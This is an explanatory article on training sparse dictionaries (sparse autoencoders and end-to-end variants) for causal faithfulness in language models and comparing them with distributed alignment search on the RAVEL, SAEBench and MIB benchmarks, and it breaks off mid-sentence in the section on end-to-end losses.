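# Training sparse dictionaries for causal faithfulness, and how they compare with distributed alignment search

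## What would make a dictionary causally faithful?

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions that approximates a vector inside a neural network as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. Interpretability researchers train these dictionaries on language models because a single neuron rarely corresponds to a single concept, and they hope that each of the dictionary's directions, or units, will. The most common kind, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns only to reproduce the vectors it receives. This doesn't ensure that its units help produce the model's behaviour, so several newer training objectives try to achieve that directly. Dictionaries are usually compared with distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that looks for the part of a vector carrying one concept chosen in advance, such as the country a city is in. Using *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability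 methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that DAS was the best method for locating such concepts and that SAE units were no better than raw neurons.

### Activations, layers and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token, at each layer, by a list of numbers called the activation vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that passes from the bottom of the network to the top. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Everything a layer contributes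 has to pass through the residual stream, so Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) look for concepts there in *RAVEL*, a benchmark on facts about cities, people and other entities. In their model, Llama2-7B, the vector has 4,096 coordinates. "Neuron" below means one such coordinate.

A vector with $d$ coordinates has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. Text has far more than a few thousand distinguishable properties, so a model that gives each useful property its own direction must let some directions overlap. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, this is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks that did this. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a minimal example with three colours in two dimensions. Three directions in a plane can't all be mutually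 perpendicular, so a reading of one colour also picks up some of another.

This interference does little harm if few features are active at once. A nonlinear decoder can then suppress the small stray readings, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, though it also shrinks the true values. The toy results may not fully carry over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from them, and later work has found some features with a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

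### The standard sparse autoencoder

If a model does store many rarely active features as overlapping directions, one can try to recover them by learning a set of directions larger than the space and insisting that few be active at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. For an activation vector $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$ and $n$ latents,

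$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The number $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, and the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, the thing that latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it is active. Training minimises

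$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The penalty is a substitute for L0, the average number of latents active on a token, which has no useful gradient. However, it also shrinks the latents that remain active. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK encoder, $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. They used this method to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

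Neither loss includes the model's next-token prediction or anything else downstream of $x$. A good reconstruction also doesn't determine which latents a dictionary learns. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained dictionaries from different random starting points on a small transformer that had learned an arithmetic task. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between the dictionaries' decoder directions kept rising for more than a thousand epochs. At epoch 20, two dictionaries could reconstruct equally well even though their latents matched hardly better than chance.

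### Four meanings of "faithful"

Interpretability papers use "faithful" to mean at least four different things, and achieving one does not guarantee achieving the next. Mueller and colleagues complain that the term is overloaded even in research on circuits (subgraphs of a model that account for a behaviour), where some researchers mean that a circuit helps performance and others mean that it contains every component with a measurable effect, good or bad.

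*Reconstructing the activation* is the weakest. The dictionary's output $\hat{x}$ lies close to $x$, as the SAE loss demands.

*Preserving the output* requires more than a small squared error. To test it, an experimenter replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model is running and measures how much the next-token predictions change, using either KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) or the increase in cross-entropy loss. Real dictionaries always leave some error, and two errors of the same length can change the predictions by very different amounts. For a small error $e = \hat{x} - x$, the KL divergence is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} e^{\top} F e$, where the matrix $F$ depends on how the later layers respond to each direction. The squared error is $e^{\top} e$, which weights all directions equally. Training on squared error therefore penalizes an error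 in a direction that the later layers ignore as heavily as an equally large error in a direction that determines the next word.

Gurnee (2024) found that SAE errors raise the model's loss more than random errors do, a result that *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) restates. However, Gao and colleagues report that KL divergence follows a clean power law in squared error across dictionaries of different sizes at fixed L0, so squared error tracks KL divergence fairly well within one recipe. The relation no longer holds when they change $k$ after training. How good a dictionary looks also depends on the scale used to report its loss. Their largest dictionary recovers 98.2% of the loss caused by setting the activation to zero. By their preferred measure, the same dictionary leaves GPT-4 with the language-modelling loss of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

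An end-to-end SAE is trained directly on output loss, but even a perfect result would not show that it preserves the model's computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which turn the same input into the same output by different steps. The problem is most relevant to transcoders, sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, because they replace part of the computation and could do it differently. Transcoders preserve an MLP's effect reasonably well. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) rates them at least on par with SAEs on faithfulness in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Whether they use the same mechanism is harder to check in a language model, where nobody knows the true one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* therefore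 uses a toy model of Boolean logic with a known mechanism. Transcoders that span several layers could rewrite its chain of successive steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match its behaviour.

The last achievement is *containing units that stand for a named variable*, so that one latent, or a small group of them, carries the country of a city and nothing else. A dictionary can achieve the others without this one, and Gao and colleagues give what is arguably the clearest example. Their hypothetical dictionary is infinitely wide, with a latent for every point in the space and exactly one active at a time. Its reconstruction is perfect, so the output is too, and the untouched later layers carry out the same computation as before. But each latent represents one whole activation vector, so none stands for "country" or anything else one could name. Conversely, finding the part of a vector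 that carries the country reveals nothing about the rest of the computation.

DAS measures this last kind of faithfulness, and a dictionary has to score well on it to narrow the gap.

### Interchange interventions

If a classifier can predict the country from a set of features, that is only weak evidence that the model uses them. A stronger test is to change the features and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. An interchange intervention, often called activation patching, does this by replacing the features' values with those from another input.

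Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, use cities. Take a base prompt, "Paris is a city in the country of", which the model completes with "France", and a source prompt with Tokyo in place of Paris. The experimenter runs the model on the source prompt and records the values of the candidate features at the city token. Then the model runs on the base prompt, and at the same layer and token the experimenter overwrites those features with the recorded values and lets the remaining layers finish. In their notation, with model $\mathcal{M}$, features $F$, base $b$ and source $s$,

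$$f = \mathrm{get}(\mathcal{M}, s, F), \qquad \hat{y} = \mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow f}(b).$$

If $F$ carries the country, $\hat{y}$ should be "Japan".

This result alone proves little, because swapping the entire vector would also yield "Japan", as the model would then be processing Tokyo. A second test makes the same swap on the base prompt "Paris is a city in the continent of", where the answer should stay "Europe". Features that pass both tests isolate the country attribute. For features meant to carry the continent, the continent prompt should yield "Asia" and the country prompt should still yield "France".

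The method borrows values from a real input because most values one could write into a network never occur in it, and its response to them would be hard to interpret. This only partly solves the problem. Each swapped value occurs naturally, but the swap can produce a vector that encodes a city in both Japan and Europe, and no such city exists. Country also entails continent, and a model may store the two so closely together that they can't be cleanly separated. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no method is guaranteed a perfect score.

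Intervening on an SAE's latents also introduces reconstruction error. One has to encode the vector, change some entries of $z$ and decode again, and the decoded vector differs from the original even if one changes nothing. Huang and colleagues note that the encoding is invertible only when the reconstruction error is zero. Adding the missing part $x - \hat{x}$ back after the swap removes this error. But any country information in that part then still comes from Paris, because the swap doesn't change it.

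### Distributed alignment search

Earlier methods of this kind searched by brute force for sets of neurons to match each variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a small example to show why this search can miss obvious structure.

Their network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive, which is correct for every input. The network has a separate variable for its first input, but that variable is spread over both neurons, so swapping one neuron does not transplant it. When the base is $(0,1)$ and the source is $(1,1)$, transplanting only the first input should produce $(1,1)$ and the answer "true". Swapping $h_1$ gives $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 =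 -0.26$, which is "false". Undoing the rotation makes the first coordinate exactly the first input. Swapping that coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.08, which is "true".

DAS finds such a rotation by gradient descent. For the Paris example it works as follows.

1. Run the model on the base and source prompts and record the activation vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ at a chosen layer and token.
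2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, random at first. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a space without stretching it, so its transpose undoes it exactly.
3. Overwrite the first $k$ coordinates of $Rh_b$ with those of $Rh_s$.
4. Multiply by $R^{\top}$, put the result back into the model and let the later layers finish the base prompt.
5. Compare the prediction with the counterfactual label, "Japan", by cross-entropy loss, and adjust $R$ to reduce it.

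The language model stays frozen throughout. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are the $k$ directions selected by the first rows of $R$, then steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$h^{*} = h_b + UU^{\top}(h_s - h_b),$$

that is, the base vector moves to the source's position inside a $k$-dimensional subspace and stays put everywhere else. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the remainder as a subspace for activity irrelevant to the variables under study. Huang and colleagues learn only the $k$ directions, since a full rotation is expensive. For a vector of 4,096 coordinates it has 16.8 million entries.

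The experimenter chooses the layer, the token and $k$ by hand, although *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. The experimenter also chooses the labels. The plain DAS that Huang and colleagues test trains only on answers that should change, and intervening on the subspace it finds for one attribute of a city often changes other attributes too. Their multi-task version adds a loss for answers that should stay the same.

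*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls strategies of this kind "what-then-where", because researchers first state the algorithm and then look for its variables in the activations. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the stated algorithm agree. In the original experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. DAS scored 100% for an algorithm that first computes whether each pair is equal, while brute-force search over neurons scored 60%. These scores were measured on the training data, and it is reasonable to ask whether a method with so many free parameters could fit any hypothesis.

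Distributed alignment search apparently cannot fit just any algorithm to a model. Wu and colleagues asked Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, whether a price lies between two bounds, and tested four algorithms that would all solve the task. The two that check the price against a boundary matched or exceeded the model's own accuracy of 85%. The other two, one of which computes the distance from the midpoint, peaked at about 72%, compared with 60% for a random rotation.

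Two of Geiger and colleagues' checks show limits of DAS. In one, they ran it on untrained networks, which answer at chance. The search achieved nothing in small networks, but when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, it found directions in the random structure that steered the output. In the other, they used a model that judges whether one sentence entails another. DAS found a perfect subspace for the relation between two words ("dog" entails "mammal"), but that subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word, so it represented the words from which the relation is computed. A perfect DAS score shows that swapping a subspace has the same effect as swapping the variable, but not that the model has computed the variable.

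### Mask selection, and what each method knows

An SAE arrives with thousands or millions of latents and no indication of which ones concern countries. To put it through the same test, somebody has to choose the latents to swap. Mask selection (DBM, for desiderata-based or differential binary masking) learns the choice. Each feature gets a trainable number $m_i$, and the intervention mixes base and source values:

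$$f = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big) \odot f_b + \sigma(m/T) \odot f_s .$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps each entry to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss on counterfactual labels as DAS and lowers the temperature $T$ until every entry becomes 0 (which keeps the base value) or 1 (which takes the source value). Huang and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the number of selected features small. The procedure works on any list of features. Applying it to the raw coordinates of the activation vector gives the neuron baseline, which a dictionary has to beat to be worth using.

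A mask can select directions but cannot rotate them. In the AND network above, a mask over the two neurons has four settings. Swapping neither neuron, or only one, gives the wrong answer for base $(0,1)$ and source $(1,1)$. Swapping both gives the right answer there but fails for base $(0,0)$ with the same source, where transplanting the first input alone should leave the answer "false". No mask works in both cases, however good the labels, but a rotation of 20 degrees solves the problem completely. A mask over SAE features has the same limitation if training has not produced the directions that the test needs.

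The methods use quite different information. SAE training uses only activations from general text. Mask selection uses labelled pairs of prompts, but only to choose among features that are already fixed. DAS uses labelled pairs to build the features themselves, for the same variable it is later tested on. Published tables can obscure these differences. For example, Huang and colleagues list their SAE as having no supervision, which is true of the dictionary, but they picked its latents with a classifier trained on attribute labels.

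The comparison with DAS is in one sense clearly unfair to the SAE, and Chaudhary and Geiger treat DAS as a "skyline", an upper mark to measure against. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a defence of SAEs, argue that the dictionaries are best at discovering concepts nobody specified, and that the disappointing results come from tasks that start from a known concept. Any comparison with DAS is such a task, because someone must name the variable and write the labels before DAS can be trained. A dictionary that does badly on it may still find concepts that no one thought to look for, but each of those would need its own interchange intervention before anyone could claim that the model uses it.

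## How large is the gap, and how is it measured?

DAS outscores standard SAE latents by 11 to 13 points out of 100 at isolating facts about cities in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. This gap comes from MIB, which takes the prompts for this test from RAVEL, and depends on several design choices in both.

### RAVEL

Huang and colleagues collected five types of entity: 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Each type has at least four attributes. For cities, these are country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. Some attributes, such as country and continent, are closely related. Latitude and longitude are hardly related, although both are numbers.

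The base prompt always asks for an attribute. The source prompt may do the same, or it may be a Wikipedia sentence that only mentions the entity. For Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept only entities and prompt templates on which the model was usually right, with 94% to 97% accuracy depending on the type. They then tested each method separately on entities and on templates it had not seen in training.

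Suppose features $F$ are meant to carry attribute $A$. Write $A_E$ for the value of $A$ for the base entity $E$, and $A_{E'}$ for its value for the source entity $E'$. The cause score is the share of swaps, on prompts that ask for $A$, after which the model gives the source's value:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\hat{y} = A_{E'}\big].$$

The isolation score uses prompts that ask for some other attribute $B$, where the answer should stay as it was. It averages over all the other attributes of that entity type:

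$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\big[\hat{y} = B_{E}\big].$$

The final score, called Disentangle, is the plain average of the two.

On this average, an intervention that does nothing scores about 50, because it leaves every answer unchanged and so scores close to 100 on isolation and close to 0 on cause. On Llama2-7B the SAE scored 48.6 on new entities and 46.8 on new templates, which is no better than doing nothing. This is because swapping the chosen latents mostly had no effect. For cities, isolation was 81.9 but cause was only 23.7, and cause fell to 5.0 for the language attribute.

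Plain DAS had the opposite problem on cities, with a cause score of 73.0 and an isolation score of 51.3. The multi-task version had a lower cause score (57.1) but a much higher isolation score (89.8). Across all five entity types, multi-task DAS scored 60.1 on new entities and 65.6 on new templates, which was 11.5 and 18.8 points above the SAE. A multi-task mask over neurons scored about 54 on both tests.

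These results probably understate how well SAEs can perform. Huang and colleagues trained a fairly small dictionary of 16,384 latents and used a classifier to select those that predict an attribute, which may not be the ones that change the model's answer. Later benchmarks replaced the classifier with mask selection. Even the multi-task version of DAS could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. These pairs were hard for all five supervised methods, so some of the gap between DAS and a perfect score may be due to the model.

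### The version inside SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out to compare dictionaries with one another. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the middle layers of Gemma-2 2B and of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The dictionaries had roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with L0 from 20 to 1,000, and all saw the same data in the same order. Each gets eight scores:

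- Loss recovered is the share of the model's next-token performance that survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation, measured against setting the activation to zero.
- Automated interpretability is the accuracy with which a language model, having described a latent from examples, predicts which other texts activate it.
- Sparse probing trains a classifier for a labelled concept, such as a text's language or sentiment, on only a few latents, usually one.
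- Feature absorption concerns latents with arbitrary gaps. A latent for "starts with S" may stay silent on some S-words because more specific latents have taken them over.
- Unlearning pushes latents to negative values to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and checks that other knowledge remains.
- Spurious correlation removal zeroes a few latents to rid a classifier of an unwanted cue, for example gender in a classifier of professions.
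- Targeted probe perturbation zeroes the latents for one class and checks that only that class's classifier suffers.
- The RAVEL score is the Disentangle average described above.

RAVEL is the only one of these tests that uses interchange interventions, and the only one for which Karvonen and colleagues also report a DAS-based score. The classifier tests for spurious correlations and targeted perturbation never run the model's later layers, so a good result on them does not show that the model uses the latents.

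Karvonen and colleagues' version of RAVEL is narrower than the original. It covers cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender), and keeps the 500 entities and 90 templates that the model handles best. They trained a multi-task mask to choose the latents, using 7,000 examples, half of which should lead to a changed answer, and tested it on another 3,000. They also trained a multi-task DAS rotation and a mask together, which reached 0.87. They gave this combination ten passes over the training data and the mask alone two, because the combination has more parameters.

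In the usual range of L0, Matryoshka SAEs got the best RAVEL scores. Their latents are arranged in nested groups, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. They reconstruct slightly worse than some other dictionaries, so ranking by reconstruction would have missed them. RAVEL scores also tended to be higher when more latents were active, with the best results above an L0 of 400. A new training objective could therefore score higher on RAVEL only because it produces a denser dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each method at several levels of sparsity and comparing whole curves.

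### What happens to the reconstruction error

The benchmarks treat the reconstruction error differently during a swap. Let $z_b$ and $z_s$ be the latents of the base and the source, $m$ the mask, and $\hat{x}_b$ the reconstruction of the base vector $x_b$. If the experimenter simply decodes the mixed latents, the later layers receive

$$h^{*} = \hat{x}_b + W_{\text{dec}}\big(m \odot (z_s - z_b)\big).$$

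If the experimenter then adds the base's error $x_b - \hat{x}_b$ back, they receive

$$h^{*} = x_b + W_{\text{dec}}\big(m \odot (z_s - z_b)\big).$$

The second form is the closer match to DAS, which also starts from the true base vector.

Huang and colleagues use the first form, with the decoder alone as the inverse mapping. Karvonen and colleagues add the reconstruction error back in some of their other tests but not in RAVEL, because including it lowered the cause score and often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02. Mueller and colleagues include the base input's reconstruction error in every SAE intervention in MIB.

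The drop probably comes from traces of the base entity that remain in the error. Leaving the error out removes them, but it also removes anything else the dictionary missed. So the better score in SAEBench comes partly from damaging the activation, which can raise the score more when the dictionary's error is larger. Because the two conventions differ, an SAE's scores on SAEBench and MIB are not directly comparable.

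| | RAVEL | SAEBench | MIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for the main results | Llama2-7B | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B |
| How latents are chosen | linear classifier | multi-task mask | mask |
| Reconstruction error | left out | left out | base's error added back |
| Supervised comparison | DAS and multi-task DAS | multi-task DAS with a mask | DAS |

### MIB's results

MIB compares SAEs with DAS in its track for locating variables, which is separate from its track for circuits. For each task, Mueller and colleagues define a small causal model with named variables and score each method by its interchange intervention accuracy against that model. On RAVEL, the intervention should change the model's answer for the half of the base prompts that are about the swapped attribute, and leave the answer unchanged for the other half. DAS and the masks train on labels from the causal model,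 so even plain DAS is penalised here for changing the wrong attribute.

The SAEs come from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and were trained without a causal objective. Each method works on the residual stream at every layer, using the best of a few hand-picked tokens. The table gives the score at the best layer for Gemma-2 2B, with the average over layers in parentheses.

| Features swapped | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position | Answer letter | Carry |
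|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 85 (75) | 67 (57) | 70 (62) | 93 (77) | 97 (95) | 35 (31) |
| Neurons with a mask | 71 (66) | 65 (53) | 58 (54) | 84 (63) | 99 (84) | 43 (33) |
| SAE latents with a mask | 72 (64) | 56 (49) | 59 (53) | 65 (51) | 90 (73) | 44 (32) |
| Principal components with a mask | 70 (63) | 53 (47) | 56 (50) | 81 (52) | 96 (57) | 44 (32) |
| Whole vector | 62 (48) | 57 (49) | 56 (45) | 77 (44) | 100 (61) | 35 (29) |

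The first three columns are the RAVEL attributes. At the best layer, SAE latents and neurons are nearly tied on continent and language, but neurons score nine points higher on country. The SAE's score of 56 on country is no better than that from swapping the whole vector, and not far above the score of about 50 that an intervention with no effect would get. In Llama-3.1 8B, the SAE scores lower than the neurons on all three attributes (72, 57 and 57 against 80, 59 and 64), and DAS scores higher than both (83, 64 and 70). Principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, do slightly worse than SAE latents on RAVEL when averaged over layers, although Mueller and colleagues describe SAE latents as the weakest of the masked features overall.

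The next two columns come from multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four lettered options. Mueller and colleagues suppose that the model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. To separate position from letter, they use source prompts in which the correct option has moved, the letters have changed, or both. If the correct option is third in the source prompt, swapping in that position should make the model answer with the letter of the third option in the base prompt.

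The letter is easy to transfer at the best layer because the last token's vector already encodes the next token at the end of the network, so swapping the whole vector is bound to work. The position is a more useful test, and the SAE does badly on it, scoring 65 compared with 93 for DAS, 84 for neurons and 77 for the whole vector. The SAE also scores below the whole vector in Llama-3.1 (65 against 68), and in both models on ARC (Easy), a set of school science questions in the same format (70 against 74 and 67 against 72).

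Carefully chosen latents could do worse than a whole-vector swap because a mask over SAE latents can't reproduce that swap in MIB. The base's reconstruction error stays in place even if every latent is swapped, whereas a mask over neurons can always reproduce the full swap by selecting every neuron. Some of the SAE's deficit on position could come from information that the dictionary never captured, which a better choice of latents would not fix. Training the mask on few examples may also contribute, since the simple multiple-choice set has only about a hundred questions to learn from.

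The last column covers the carry in addition. In 17 + 25, the units sum to more than nine, so a one is carried to the tens. Replacing that carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Gemma-2, every method is at chance on this variable. Scores in Llama-3.1 are somewhat higher (65 for DAS, 58 for neurons and 55 for SAE latents), but Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success. DAS appeared to find the carry in the middle layers when the source prompts differed from the base only in the carry. They suspect that it had instead found the tens digit of the answer, which always changes with the carry in those prompts. DAS failed completely with randomly chosen source prompts.

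These models may have no carry variable, or the variable may not lie in a linear subspace. In either case, there is no gap for a dictionary to close, because the supervised method has found nothing that the dictionary missed.

### Measuring how much of the gap a dictionary closes

To compare objectives across tasks, it helps to express an improvement as a share of the distance still to cover. For a new dictionary, a reference dictionary and DAS,

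$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{ref}}}{s_{\text{DAS}} - s_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Zero means that the new dictionary does as well as the reference, one means that it matches DAS, and a negative value means that it does worse than the reference. MIB's results can illustrate the formula, with the standard SAE as the reference and the neurons in place of a new dictionary. On country in Gemma-2, the neurons close $(65-56)/(67-56) = 0.82$ of the gap. On continent, the result is $(71-72)/(85-72) = -0.08$. A new objective that closes less than 82% of the country gap would therefore still do worse than using no dictionary.

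All three scores have to come from the same model, layer and metric, because the supervised score changes with each of them. On country, for example, DAS leads the SAE by 11 points at the best layers and by 8 on average over layers, but comparing the SAE's best-layer score (56) with DAS's average (57) would shrink the gap to 1 point. MIB's best-layer figures may also mix layers, because each method is scored at its own best layer. Averages over layers avoid this problem, and they change some conclusions. On continent, the neurons' gap closure is slightly negative at the best layers but $(66-64)/(75-64) = 0.18$ with the averages.

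Comparing scores across benchmarks is worse. The three DAS scores for cities in MIB average 74, while the supervised score in SAEBench is 87. A dictionary that scored 74 on SAEBench would appear to match DAS if it were compared with the MIB average, but it would be 13 points below the supervised score on SAEBench.

The formula also works only when DAS scores clearly higher than the SAE, because the gap between them is the denominator. For the carry in Gemma-2, the SAE scores 44 and DAS 35, so the denominator is negative and the ratio is meaningless. If DAS led by only two or three points, tiny changes in score would produce large percentages.

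### DAS is not a fixed ceiling

DAS does not necessarily give the best possible score. Neurons score slightly higher on the answer letter in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues also did not search exhaustively for good settings, and fixed the DAS subspace at an eighth of the residual stream for RAVEL and at 16 dimensions for the answer position.

A public competition soon produced higher scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team entered the variable track with two extensions of DAS. The simpler one passes the rotated features through tanh, a function that maps every number to between −1 and 1. The other adds a small neural network that mixes the features during training. On RAVEL in Llama-3.1, the simpler version scored 89 for continent, 79 for country and 79 for language at the best layer. The version with the neural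 network did almost exactly as well.

Standard SAEs trail the new method by much more than they trail DAS. On country, the gap is 22 points rather than 7, so a two-point improvement in a dictionary would close only 9% of the gap to the new method, compared with 29% of the gap to DAS. On the carry, the simpler version only matched DAS, at 65, and the team did not submit RAVEL results for Gemma-2.

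It is unclear how much of the improvement reflects something in the model. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough mapping could learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. This is a little less worrying because the small network added almost nothing to the simpler version, and the simpler version did not create a carry variable. Still, linear DAS is the safer reference for now, because it has scores on both models and a more restricted form. A dictionary that scores as well as linear DAS will match a strong supervised method, but it may not find everything that supervision can.

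### How large a difference is real?

MIB gives one number per cell and no error bars, but we can estimate the noise from the size of the test sets. If a method succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ independent examples, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Arad and colleagues list 1,000 test examples for RAVEL. At a score of 60, the standard error is about 1.5 points for one method and 2.2 points for the difference between two methods, so a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

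By this rough standard, the one-point leads of SAE latents over neurons on continent and language are too small to distinguish from sampling error. The nine-point deficit on country and the 11 to 13 points that separate SAEs from DAS are too large for sampling error to explain. The simple multiple-choice test has only 50 examples, so a score of 65 has a standard error of almost 7 points. The 28-point gap to DAS on answer position is still convincing with so few examples. The 12-point deficit to the whole vector would be weak evidence alone, but a smaller deficit also appears on the science questions, which have 1,188 test examples.

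The calculation is too strict in one respect, because both methods are tested on the same prompts and some of their errors will coincide. It is also too lenient, because it ignores chance gains from picking the best of many layers and variation between training runs. Two SAEs trained with the same objective can learn different latents from different random initializations, so a single pair of dictionaries can't show that one objective is better than another.

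SAEBench has larger test sets for RAVEL, but its other scores vary in how well they distinguish between dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse probing scores fell within a narrow range across designs, sizes and levels of sparsity, and they note that Gao and colleagues called a similar metric "quite noisy" even over 61 datasets. They consider spurious correlation removal and absorption more informative, since Matryoshka SAEs led the other designs by 30% to 40% on those metrics. With 3,000 examples on RAVEL, a difference between two dictionaries deserves attention only if it is at least 2 or 3 points, and leaving out the reconstruction error can account for 2 points by itself.

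The noise matters even more for gap closure, which divides one small difference by another. The standard SAE and DAS differ by 11 points on country, so an uncertainty of 2.2 points in a new dictionary's gain becomes an uncertainty of 0.2 in the share of the gap it closes, before counting the noise in the gap itself.

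## What changes when a dictionary is trained through the rest of the model?

An SAE trained to preserve the model's predictions can degrade them less than half as much as a standard SAE with the same number of active latents. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) showed this with GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They called the method end-to-end training because the SAE replaces the activation vector at one layer, but its loss is computed from the model's output. It is less clear whether the later layers then compute the output in their usual way.

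### A dictionary with room for one latent

Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates. One, $u$, is either 10 or −10, and the other, $v$, is either 1 or −1. All four combinations are equally common. The later layers ignore $u$ and use $v$ to answer a yes-or-no question. They give "yes" a probability of 0.9 if $v$ is 1, 0.1 if it is −1 and 0.5 if it is 0. The dictionary has a single latent, which together with the bias can reproduce one coordinate exactly but leaves the other at its average of zero.

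If the latent covers $u$, the reconstruction lacks $v$ and the squared error is $1^2 = 1$ on every input. The later layers now receive $v = 0$, so they always give "yes" a probability of 0.5. The KL divergence between this prediction and the original one is

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 .$$

If the latent covers $v$, the squared error is $10^2 = 100$, but the prediction doesn't change and the KL divergence is zero.

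| The latent covers | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ (large, ignored) | 1 | 0.51 |
| $v$ (small, decisive) | 100 | 0 |

A dictionary trained on squared error therefore represents $u$ and loses everything the answer depends on, while one trained on KL divergence represents $v$. The example exaggerates the difference, since a real dictionary has thousands of latents and could represent both coordinates. But usually only a few dozen are active on a token, so each one used for something like $u$ leaves one fewer for something like $v$.

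GPT-2 small has a direction that resembles $u$. It is the direction along which activations before layer 10 vary most, with huge values at the first token of a text and smaller outliers at the markers between documents. At all the other tokens, Braun and colleagues replaced the component along this direction with its value from a different text. The predictions hardly changed (a KL divergence of 0.01). Doing the same to any of the other 29 directions with the most variance changed them more. The standard SAE still reproduced the component accurately. It had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from this direction, in a region where an end-to-end SAE had only two. The end-to-end SAE reproduced the component almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262).

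Such directions can also make a standard SAE look better than it is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that very large activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance on a single direction. A dictionary can then explain 99.96% of the total variance and still miss a third of the variance outside that direction. The paper also found that the latents that reconstruct this direction dominate the rankings when latents are scored by the damage from removing them, so we can't conclude that the direction is useless. The GPT-2 experiment above shows only that the exact value along the direction is unimportant at most tokens.

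### The two losses

With $x$, $z$ and $\hat{x}$ as before, suppose the dictionary sits at layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers. Running the later layers on $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$ gives altered vectors $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ at each later layer $k$ and an altered output distribution $\hat{y}$, where the original model has $x^{(k)}$ and $y$. Braun and colleagues train one kind of end-to-end SAE on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \varphi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

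and another on

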